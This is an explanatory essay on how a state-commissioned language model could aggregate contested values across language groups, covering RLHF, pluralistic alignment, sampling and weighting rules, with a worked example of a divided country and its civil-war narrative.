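# Aggregating values in one language model for a linguistically and politically divided nation

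## The problem: one model, one state, many publics

A large language model is a program that writes text, such as an answer to a question, a few letters at a time. Governments now buy or build these models to answer citizens' questions, support teaching and help officials with policy work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland, whose model is named Apertus, among the states that have backed their own.

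Most questions people ask such a model have answers that nobody disputes. Some, such as how to describe a civil war or whether to admit more immigrants, divide the population, and the model still has to respond. Value aggregation turns many people's differing values into one rule, score or pattern of behaviour for a model. This is harder in a country with several languages, because groups that disagree also read and write different texts, and the model learns from those texts.

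### How a language model gets its values

Values enter a model at several stages, and at some of them nobody is thinking about values at all.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

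A language model can pick up a government's opinions from the text it learns a language from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, gave an older Meta model extra pretraining on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The researchers also audited models in the languages of 37 countries and found that answers were friendlier to the government where the press was less free. The audit shows only a correlation, but the retraining experiment supplies a plausible mechanism. Smaller languages seem especially exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web text in some of them, with Uyghur the highest. A government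 that controls the press may therefore have already influenced a model's answers before it commissions the model.

Post-training, which turns the raw predictor into an assistant, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage may matter more for values than the better-known ones that follow. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 contested questions to several models at many points during training and sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose. When they fine-tuned a small model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks meant to teach instruction-following, it barely moved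 towards neutrality and became 0.15 more likely to support immigration.

After fine-tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely undid the values set by fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, training on it did change the model's values. A state that asks its citizens to compare answers to divisive questions would be collecting this second kind of data.

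A written constitution can replace much of the human labour. In the original method from the AI company Anthropic, as Lambert describes it, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and engineers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then uses one of the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these comparisons replace human ones. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, describes a wider use, in which the company's Claude models draw on the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic has also reported that training a model on machine-written documents about the constitution improved its conduct, and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

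Engineers now use models as judges for much more than applying constitutions, often with a checklist of criteria for each prompt. The appeal is price, since Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. But a model judge tends to make the same errors each time, such as favouring its own answers, while human judgments vary. In a divided country, consistent errors are probably worse because they would keep affecting the same people.

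The last of these is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the service's operator places before every conversation. It steers the model's behavior without changing the trained model itself. An official with access could rewrite it in an afternoon, and users do not normally see it.

### Disagreement as noise, disagreement as votes

Engineers usually describe the reward model as an estimate. There is a better answer, people perceive it imperfectly, and enough comparisons will average the mistakes away. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of a person preferring answer *y* to answer *y′* is

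P(*y* over *y′*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), with σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)),

where *r* is the score. If 60% of comparisons favour X over Y, the best fit places X about 0.41 above Y, because σ(0.41) is roughly 0.6.

Two different populations can produce those data. In one, everybody has the same taste, X is slightly better by that taste, and people choose Y by mistake 40% of the time. In the other, 60% of people prefer X, 40% prefer Y, and nobody makes mistakes. The pooled data look identical unless someone has recorded who made each comparison.

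The difference between the two populations matters in the next step of training. In the idealised solution given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training multiplies the model's earlier odds of X against Y by e^(β × gap), where engineers set β to control how strongly training favours high scores. If the odds start even, the model gives X 60% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 10. For the population that shares one taste, this is an improvement, since X is the better answer. For the divided population, it means that two people in five almost never get the answer they prefer, because of an engineer's choice of β. This is why Halpern and colleagues treat fitting one reward to people who disagree as a collective decision. They show that, under ideal conditions, the fitted reward ranks answers as an old voting rule, the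 Borda count, would.

Common practice tends to treat disagreement between annotators as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a well-known set of 321,600 human comparisons, and flags 38.97% of them as probable noise, while conceding that preference data rest on subjective evaluation. The estimate does not separate careless labels from those that reflect annotators' convictions. Some pipelines remove evidence of disagreement earlier. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a "majority wins" procedure that keeps only the most common label for each item, so a 60–40 split enters the training data as if it were unanimous. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that alignment datasets filter out examples on which people agree too little.

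The engineers are partly right. People do misread and click at random, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some responses come from people who had no preference until they were asked for one. Not every click expresses a political conviction, but someone has to decide which ones do, because the comparisons alone don't show it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators, the people who compare a model's answers, may have. In the first, they extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so disagreement is noise and the designers may overrule anyone. In the second, they supply evidence, and how to treat disagreement depends on the subject. A majority is a fair guide to a plain fact, but if the aim is to measure what the community believes, the split is itself the finding. In the third,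 they hold some authority as representatives of the public, and how to combine their judgments is a question of fairness that statistics cannot settle. On Coyne's account, that authority needs a random or representative selection of people and, most likely, the designers' consent to be bound. A state that says its model reflects the nation has claimed something close to the third role for its annotators, so it can hardly delete the minority's answers as errors.

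### The commissioning principal and two kinds of capture

AI developers already use the word "principal". In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply it to those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, but not to third parties, whose interests it should only consider. A state that orders a model is less directly involved in its use than any user, but has more power. The commissioning principal is the body that orders the model, pays for it and accepts or rejects the result. It need not be a ministry. Lu and colleagues also count state-backed research institutes as government, along with private firms if the state has enough leverage to make them put national objectives first.

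How much a government can change a model it commissions depends on how it obtained the model. A government that rents access to a foreign company's model controls little beyond the system prompt. If it adapts an openly released model, it also chooses the example answers and comparisons used to fine-tune it. Lu and colleagues note that building a model from scratch gives it control of every aspect of training, including the model's values and knowledge.

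Two things can go wrong with that control, and they call for different remedies.

Majority capture occurs when a group with more than half of the input gets its way on all, or nearly all, contested questions. Coyne observes that losers have the most reason to accept majority rule when there are many votes on many issues, because those who lose today may win tomorrow. When the same language group forms the majority on question after question, everyone else loses that chance, even if no official has done anything wrong.

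Incumbent capture occurs when officeholders or the people running the process get results that the public's input would not have produced. The clearest real case is China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations there that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. Subtler forms are possible wherever officials pick the participants, word the questions or edit the outcome.

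Three kinds of method are meant to give the public a say in a model's values. One is a collective constitution, a written list of principles drawn up from public input and used to train the model. Anthropic has experimented with this, using principles that members of the public wrote.

Pluralistic alignment means training a model to represent several value systems instead of one average. Such a model might set out the main positions on a disputed question, or answer differently for different communities.

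A jury is a small group of people, drawn from the public by lot or by quota, who decide how the model should answer a contested question. In a simulated jury, software predicts how each member of a chosen panel would judge an answer and counts the predictions as votes.

### The running example

Imagine a country with three language groups, A, B and C. Two generations ago it went through a civil conflict, most of it fought in the region where B lives. The dates and the death toll are common ground. What people dispute is the sentence that sums the conflict up, and the state's new model will have to write that sentence for schoolchildren, journalists and anyone else who asks. It has three candidate answers:

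- X: the army put down an armed rebellion.
- Y: some citizens remember a rebellion and others a struggle for self-rule, and the country has not settled the question.
- Z: the army crushed a movement for self-rule.

| Group | Share of population | Ranking, best to worst | Support for the governing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | X, Y, Z | 75% |
| B | 25% | Z, Y, X | 30% |
| C | 15% | Y, Z, X | 20% |

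C took no side in the fighting and would like to see both accounts, but as another minority it finds B's more acceptable than A's.

In a head-to-head vote, X beats either rival by 60 to 40. But 40% of the country ranks X last and 60% ranks Z last, while nobody ranks Y last. So majority voting would give X, while choosing the answer people can best tolerate would give Y.

Leaving the model alone would not avoid the choice. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines how models assign credit for inventions that several nations claim, such as insulin and the airplane. When the question was open, 11.2% of answers named one claimant and left out all the others; when the question named two claimants, the figure fell to 3.1%. Asking in the language associated with a claimant did more than anything else to get that claimant named. Disputes over inventions are milder than a civil war, but the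 result suggests that a model left alone could drift towards X in A's language and towards Z in B's.

The governing party has the support of 55.5% of the population: 45 points from A, 7.5 from B and 3 from C. About four fifths of its supporters belong to A, the language majority, but a quarter of A, or 15% of the country, does not support the party. The party can rely on A's ranking on the conflict, but A would split on a question about the party's record in office. A safeguard designed only to stop one language group from dominating the others might not protect A's opposition voters.

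### Three tests

The first test of any method is how much a bare majority can impose. If A's 60%, or the governing party's 55.5%, acts as a bloc on every contested question, how many of those questions does it win, and is there any result it still cannot obtain?

The second test is what the commissioning state can change without anyone's consent, regardless of the voting rule. Officials might be able to choose the annotators, drop an answer from the list before anyone sees it, replace the example answers used in fine-tuning, or rewrite the system prompt. A method can do well on the first test and badly on this one if it protects B and C in the count but then lets a ministry amend the result.

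The third test is who could detect the change: an ordinary user, an opposition party, a court, or only the contractor who made it. Publishing the model's principles helps up to a point. Anthropic argues that a public constitution lets people tell a model's intended behaviour from its unintended behaviour, but Lambert adds that outsiders do not know how much effort a developer puts into making the model follow it. In the invented country, the ministry could leave unchanged a published principle that calls for both accounts of the conflict, and add one line prescribing X to the system prompt. To catch the change, someone would have to ask the model the question before and after, in all three languages in case the line applied to only one.

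## Deciding which questions need a single answer

Before anyone in the invented country counts votes on X, Y and Z, someone has to decide whether there must be a single answer. Unlike a parliament, which can pass only one budget, a language model can set out several views in one reply or give different replies to different people, so some disagreements may never need settling.

### Sorting the questions

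Some questions have a legal answer. If a B speaker on trial asks whether the court must provide an interpreter, and the constitution requires one, the model's answer should be yes, however many citizens dislike the rule. Other questions have a factual answer, such as the year the fighting began, and the rest depend on values.

Many questions mix settled facts with contested judgments. The model can tell everyone the agreed dates and death toll of the civil conflict, and only the sentence that sums up the conflict is open to disagreement. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its study of 20 American controversies, which includes support for carbon taxes but leaves out whether the climate is changing.

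The most widely used definitions blur that line. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Under each definition, either evidence or popular agreement is enough. By this standard X, Y and Z are all reasonable and none is correct, which seems right. But if a large part of A came to deny a well-documented massacre, the denial would count as reasonable too. Neither definition mentions rights, although the paper allows for extra restrictions from above, such as safety rules. A state therefore needs a separate rule for rights, which it has to apply before it polls anyone.

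Bao and colleagues propose that a model first apply the hard limits of law, safety and privacy. If the request is unclear, the model then asks for clarification or holds back. The model gives several positions, personalises its answer or leaves the matter to a public decision only when there is a stable disagreement about values. This order is sensible, but it lets whoever writes the law decide first. It also depends on the model recognising which kind of question it faces. When Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 constructed hard cases, the models recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably in only 13.7% of responses.

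In research, the researchers sort the questions that need a single answer from those that don't. Governments that buy models have sometimes left this sorting to the seller. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that the companies' own tests are proprietary, use opaque methods, and don't rigorously define "neutrality". The invented country could instead leave questions about rights to its courts and questions of fact to historians and statisticians, with a body outside the ministry deciding borderline cases. They could all make mistakes, but unlike the ministry, they wouldn't be sorting questions about their own record in office.

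### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

For contested questions, Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular viewpoint when told to adopt it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population do.

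If every citizen's first choice stands for their view, the three forms treat the question about the conflict like this:

| Form | A speaker receives | B speaker receives | C speaker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of answers | X, Y and Z together | X, Y and Z together | X, Y and Z together |
| Steering by group | X | Z | Y |
| Matching the population | X 60%, Z 25%, Y 15% of the time | the same odds | the same odds |

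One design can produce all three. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a large general model that works with a pool of small "community" models, each fine-tuned on text from one community. In the experiments there were six, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each writes a comment on the user's question. For a range, the large model summarises all the comments. For steering, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested viewpoint and answers from that. For matching, it works out the probability of each possible answer once per comment, then averages the results with weights such as each community's share of the population:

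*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

The design improved coverage of the values in a reference collection by 68.5% on average, and engineers can add or remove a community without retraining the large model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that no later weighting can restore a community that has no model in the pool. If all models have equal weight and A, B and C have one each, each community has a third of the influence. But if a ministry split A's model into a northern and a southern version, A's share would rise to half even though no citizen's views had changed.

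### Matching the population

Engineers can train for matching on survey results, so that the model learns the whole spread of answers and not just the commonest. To test it, they compare the model's answer frequencies *P* with the population's frequencies *Q*. One common measure is the total variation distance:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A model that always gave X in the invented country would score 0.40. A model that never gave Y, and gave X in its place, would score 0.15, which looks respectable for a system that has erased C's first choice. Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for missing answers for this reason.

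Ordinary post-training appears to make models match a population's answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on multiple-choice survey questions. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers (on a different measure, where 0 is again a perfect match) rose from 0.36 to 0.52. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a milder account of the lost variety, in which much of it reappears in open-ended answers as single, longer replies that combine what the model would have spread over several before post-training. This can't explain the multiple-choice result, because each answer there can express only one view, but it does suggest that post-training often replaces one form of pluralism with another.

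Matching suits questions of taste. If schoolchildren ask for a folk song to sing, a model that offers each group's favourites in proportion does little harm. Matching would be indefensible for the trial question. If 30% of citizens wrongly believe that courts need not provide an interpreter, a model that reproduced public belief would misinform three defendants in ten about a right they have. The sentence about the conflict falls between these cases. The model's answers would vary across the country, but two pupils at neighbouring desks could receive X and Z without either learning that the other answer exists.

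A model can also score perfectly at the national level while failing whole groups. Suppose that each group asks in proportion to its size. The model gives X to every B and C speaker and divides its answers to A speakers into 20 parts X, 25 parts Z and 15 parts Y. The national totals are exactly 60, 25 and 15, so the distance is zero, yet everyone who ranks X last receives X. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case, with two groups whose answers the model reverses, as a mathematical possibility rather than a finding from the studies they reviewed. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found a related pattern in models trained on comparisons, where good average scores hid worse results for under-represented education groups. A state that reports only the national figure therefore has not shown that its model represents any particular group.

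### Steering, and the case for personalisation

The simplest way to steer a model is to put a label, a profile or sample judgments in the prompt. Engineers can also train on each group's feedback separately. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes benchmarks in which every candidate response has scores for particular values, so testers can request different trade-offs and check whether the model follows them.

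A change in the answers isn't enough, because a model told to answer as a B speaker may produce a caricature of one. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much closer steering brings the model to what the group really says:

gain = *D*(default answers, group's answers) − *D*(steered answers, group's answers).

If the model's default is always X and B's answer is always Z, the starting distance is 1. If steering produces Z 80% of the time, the distance falls to 0.2 and the gain is 0.8.

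The first argument for personalisation, which fits the answer to the individual user, is that a single model serves some people badly. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model trained so heavily towards one outlook that it can't leave it is of little use to anyone who doesn't share that outlook, and they cite evidence that many models lean male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. Steering also appears to avoid majority capture, because B's 25% no longer have to win a vote to hear Z. People also like answers that fit their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Americans whom Stray and colleagues surveyed rated answers written from their own side at about 0.75 and answers from the other side at less than 0.5.

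The argument against steering is that a public service has a different job from a private assistant. Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everybody trusts to several conflicting sources, each trusted by a hostile camp. Under steering, A's children learn that the army put down a rebellion, B's learn that it crushed a movement for self-rule, and each group can quote the state in support. Models drift this way even when nobody designs them to. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the views people had expressed in real online discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those views once the user had revealed a belief. Steering is also dangerous in practice because the service must know or guess each citizen's viewpoint, and a government that has fought a civil war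 should probably not keep a record of those viewpoints.

Steering by language avoids the list but misclassifies some people. The quarter of A that opposes the governing party would receive the answers the system considers typical of A. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation and pluralism as separate, because predicting one user's taste correctly does not show that a system represents the disagreement among users.

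Giving both sides the same answer may lose little goodwill on average, but more on some issues. Stray and colleagues tested a balanced format, with one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs, on 7,434 people. It scored 0.68 with the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 with the more liberal side, an average loss of less than 10% compared with an answer that simply agreed with the reader. However, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funds to social services. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". For questions about a civil war within living memory, the loss of approval would probably be closer to the loss on abortion than to the average.

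On this evidence, the case for shared answers seems stronger where the state speaks officially, as in its account of the country's history or laws. The service can still argue for a position on request. A pupil preparing for a debate should be able to get the best case for Z in any of the three languages, without the service having inferred anything about the pupil.

### Showing a range

If everyone is to receive the same reply on a contested question, a range is the obvious candidate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test for it with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant wrote down a view on three of the questions, rated how well the answers of eight models represented that view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups. They counted a viewpoint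 as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and defined

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found.

The models' average scores across all questions were between 0.35 and 0.41. The score reached only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

The formula counts a rare view as much as a common one, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control they found six viewpoints. An answer covering two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. In the invented country, a model that gave only X would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.60 weighted, so a ministry could make the model look better by publishing only the weighted score.

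*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a model directly to cover a range of perspectives. Each situation has a list of perspectives, and the model writes several replies to it. A second, smaller model pairs each perspective in a reply with at most one on the list. The reply is rewarded for the share of the list it matches, with additions for avoiding repetition and following a set format, and training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. A small model trained this way beat the modular design by 19.1%. But the list came from a dataset of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, and a language model added more wherever a situation had fewer than five. The model learns to treat this list as the full range of perspectives, so what it covers depends on who writes the list.

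A long reply can also mention every topic but represent few perspectives. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews as different invented readers and touched on 98% of the topics in human reviews, but all the models tested covered whole perspectives much less well than topics. An answer about the conflict could mention the army, the region and self-rule without stating Z. Using a model to judge balance is also risky. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models which write balanced answers still take sides when asked to judge between positions.

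Breadth also doesn't guarantee that people will see the model as neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models on 15 questions and found that people tended to see the models with better coverage as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though seven models are too few to prove much. Still, a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out minority views, and a contract that requires only neutrality might well result in such answers.

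In a review of studies up to mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found no qualifying study that measured the range of answers separately by country or subgroup. A multilingual state therefore has little evidence on whether a range of answers that satisfies one group would seem complete to another.

### What cannot be split

Whichever form the state adopts, some choices must be made once for everyone, including the model's default answer. Most people will ask about the conflict without requesting a viewpoint, and a steerable model must still tell them something. If it tells them X, most people will see the answer A prefers, and few will look for the setting that gives B's or C's.

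A refusal policy also needs a single answer, because the model either discusses the conflict or declines to. Declining favours whichever account people already hear from schools and broadcasters. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal can show no slant and still fail to win approval.

The state must also choose the order of the accounts, since a reader in a hurry may stop after the first. It could have the software shuffle them, but each reader would still see a single order, and the decision to shuffle would itself apply to everyone. The state must also choose how long each account should be. Paragraphs of equal length would give the three answers equal weight, while paragraphs in proportion to support would give X four times the space of Y. These choices need a decision rule. Later sections compare such rules, including some that give smaller groups a proportional say.

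### Removing a view for the sake of unity

Under matching, A's 60% can get at most 60% of the answers, although even that is too much on a question of rights. Under steering, A can't impose its view on a B speaker who changes the setting, but it can make that view the default. Under a range, the result depends on how a view qualifies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum level of public support as one possible filter. If the country sets it at 10%, all three answers survive. At 20%, C's answer is excluded, and at 30% only X is left. A majority that can choose the threshold can therefore exclude the other answers about the war without winning the argument.

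Those in office can influence the score more directly by changing the list of views. Suppose the ministry announces that Z endangers national unity and removes it from the list. A model that presents only X and Y now covers two views out of two, where an independent survey would give it two out of three. Retraining by the method of Fu and colleagues would not reward the model for mentioning Z. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend a validity check to guard against invented opinions, which measures the share of a model's stated views that appear on the list. A model that still presented all three views would fall from 100% to 67% on this check, because it reported a view that a quarter of the population holds.

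The ministry may not even need to change the list, because it could reclassify the question instead. A statute on national unity would turn the conflict into a matter of law, and an official commission could declare X an established fact. In either case, the question would stop counting as contested before any pluralistic method was applied to it. Reclassification would also work on the party's record in office. The 44.5% of citizens who don't support the party are too many for any plausible threshold to exclude, but a law against insulting state institutions could still remove their criticism.

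Some removals from a range are legitimate. A call to attack B's villages should be left out regardless of its support, and so should a false death toll. Such exclusions are defensible if the state published the reason for them beforehand and applies it to every group alike. "National unity" fails that test if the state only ever uses it against the account in which the army did wrong.

Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing that a view is missing. *POW* (2025) describes an audit that used writing tasks to draw out models' political positions indirectly. Most models seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. A university or an opposition party could repeat the survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues with its own sample and list of views. This is easier when everyone gets the same answers, because one tester can see what all users see, while a steered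 model has to be tested for every profile.

Proving that someone removed the view on purpose is much harder. Commercial models already miss more than half of the viewpoints in that survey, apparently without anyone ordering it, so a ministry could blame the technology for Z's absence. To rebut that, critics would need replies saved before the change, or a public list of accepted views with a dated reason for each deletion.

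## Deciding who is counted and with what weight

A list of accepted views and a vote between options both depend on who takes part. Survey researchers draw participants from a list called a sampling frame. This might be an electoral roll, a block of phone numbers or a company's pool of online volunteers, and people who aren't on it have no say in the result.

### Who belongs to the public

One choice is whether to count only citizens or all residents. Afrobarometer's *Surveys and methods* describes a polling network that interviews 1,200 to 2,400 adult citizens face to face in each of more than 30 African countries. But foreign residents would also use a state's model, as would people who belong to the country but can't prove it. Suppose 10 of every 100 residents of the invented country lack papers, all of them from B or C, because the war destroyed the registers where they lived. If only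 documented citizens count, A's share rises from 60% to two thirds, which in many countries is enough to amend a constitution.

Counting emigrants has the opposite effect. If they are B speakers driven abroad by the war, A loses its majority once there are 20 emigrants for every 100 residents. No formula can determine which count is right. People who live under an official account of a war have a claim to be heard whatever their legal status, and so do people who fled the war. The state should at least fix the rule before anyone works out how it would affect X.

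A panel can match a country's demographics without being made up only of its people. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose a panel that resembled American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They didn't filter by location, so the panel included raters from other countries.

Online surveys also miss people without internet access. Rhee and Yang, in *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, designed an online sample to match Kenya's adults by age, gender, province and education, but still got too many men, young people and residents of Nairobi. The remedy is to interview some people offline, as NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes for American households that lack internet access or avoid the web.

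Surveying speakers of small languages adds further cost. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2025) calls for a translated questionnaire for every language group likely to make up 5% of the sample, but sets a preferred maximum of six translations. Interviewers who speak a language but can't read its script work with the translator to write out the questions phonetically. Comparing two chatbot answers is harder still for someone whose language has no written form, since an interviewer would have to read both aloud.

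### Who draws the groups

Groups could be defined by a census, by how people describe themselves, or by patterns in their answers. A census covers everyone, but the state chooses its categories. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list fits every culture. The researchers still had to choose broader categories afterwards so they could analyse the replies.

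*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) collected principles for a model from 1,002 American adults and used software to sort the participants into two opinion groups by their votes on one another's statements. This avoids official categories, but the groups depend on which questions are asked. If the questions were about the conflict, software looking for two groups would probably put B and C together because both rank X last, and the grouping would hide C's wish to see both accounts. If they were about the governing party's record, the software would instead put A's opposition voters with most of B and C.

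### How many people to ask

For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is widest when *p* is one half. The table applies it to two samples of 1,000.

| Group | Proportional sample | Margin (points) | Oversampling B and C | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 4.0 | 400 | 4.9 |
| B | 250 | 6.2 | 300 | 5.7 |
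| C | 150 | 8.0 | 300 | 5.7 |
| Whole country | 1,000 | 3.1 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

If 54% of the 150 C speakers surveyed favour a principle, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 62%, so we can't tell from the survey whether most C speakers favour it.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws a set number of people at random from each, so C gets its 150 people and not, by chance, 130. Oversampling draws more people from a group than its share of the population would give. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a case where the number of Hispanic respondents rose from 291 to 543 between two polls of about 2,250 people. For the national figure, analysts then weight each person by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the second sample above, an A speaker counts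 as 1.5 people, a B speaker as 0.83 and a C speaker as 0.5. The national estimate becomes only slightly less precise.

Cutting A's sample to 400 also makes estimates less precise for A's opposition voters, who are as numerous as C. The sample would include about 100 of them instead of 150, raising their margin of error from 8 points to nearly 10.

Weighting also can't correct an unrepresentative sample within a group. *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* reports that 13.5% of the crime victims in a very large American survey were Black, against 26% in FBI figures. If only C's city-dwellers respond, weighting C more heavily just gives those city-dwellers more influence. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer categories quickly become too small. A sample of 25 young women from C, for example, would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Partial pooling, which stabilizes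 a small group's estimate by using data from the other groups, would tend to pull C's figures towards A's.

Asking a model to answer as the missing C speakers would not make up for their absence. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the finding in its title on European survey data. In the invented country, a country-level assumption would quite likely be the view of A speakers.

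Developers can also reweight raters directly in RLHF. Sana and colleagues calculated each rater's chance of being selected in a lottery over 145-person panels that met their American quotas. They trained some models on one such panel, and others on everybody's comparisons, with each rater weighted by that chance. They also averaged each rater's comparisons first, so that people who made more comparisons had no extra influence. They then judged the models against 75 principles drawn from an American public. Training on the single panel came first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat ordinary training on the whole pool. The quotas covered one attribute at a time, which is a weakness for a divided country because a panel could contain enough women and enough C speakers even if every C speaker on it were a man.

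### Three ways to weight the groups

Correcting a sample does not settle how much weight each group should get. Weighting groups by population is the obvious choice, but a state could also weight them equally or in proportion to the square root of their size.

| Rule | A | B | C | Support for X over Y | Support for governing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 25% | 15% | 60% | 55.5% |
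| Square root | 46.6% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Under the second and third rules, Y beats both its rivals and the governing party loses its majority. A ministry choosing among these rules is likely to notice that loss, which is shown in the last column.

The argument for population weights is that they treat every person alike, but they leave A's majority intact. Equal weights treat the groups as partners who founded a state together. Federations often use a partial version of this, as when each American state gets two Electoral College votes regardless of its population. Under equal weights, A can't win alone, but B and C, with 40% of the people, can outvote A whenever they agree, and one C speaker counts as much as four A speakers.

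The square-root rule has a more interesting argument behind it, which Lionel Penrose made in 1946, during the planning of the United Nations. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, set it out. Suppose that each group votes internally and then sends one delegate, who casts the group's whole weight. If people vote independently, as if tossing coins, one person's chance of tipping a group of *n* voters is about

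√(2 / (π*n*)).

A is four times the size of C, but an A speaker still has half a C speaker's chance of casting the deciding vote within their own group. To give everyone equal influence on the final result, A's delegate should have roughly twice the power of C's. The rule gives A's delegate 46.6% of the power and C's 23.3%.

The square-root rule's weak point is its assumption that people vote independently, like coin tosses. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* casts doubt on whether voters are independent in many real systems. According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), if a whole group always votes the same way, each member's power falls in proportion to the group's size rather than its square root. Kurz and colleagues conclude that square-root weights are fair when people differ mainly within groups, and population weights are fair when the groups themselves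 are polarised. This would favour population weights on the conflict, where A, B and C are as polarised as they could be.

Penrose's argument also assumes that a delegate represents each group. It might apply if each language group trained its own reward model and the state then combined the three. If engineers instead pool individual comparisons, counting each person equally already gives everyone equal influence. Giving C more than 15% would then have to be justified by the different but respectable aim of protecting a permanent minority.

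Both kinds of group weight also require each person to have one official label, so someone with a B mother and an A father must pick one. The weights give politicians a reason to preserve these labels after people have stopped caring about them. Weighting by group also hides dissent within groups. Under equal weights, A's opposition voters hold 8.3% of the total and C holds 33.3%, although the two are the same size. If each group sends a single delegate, A's opposition may have no representation at all.

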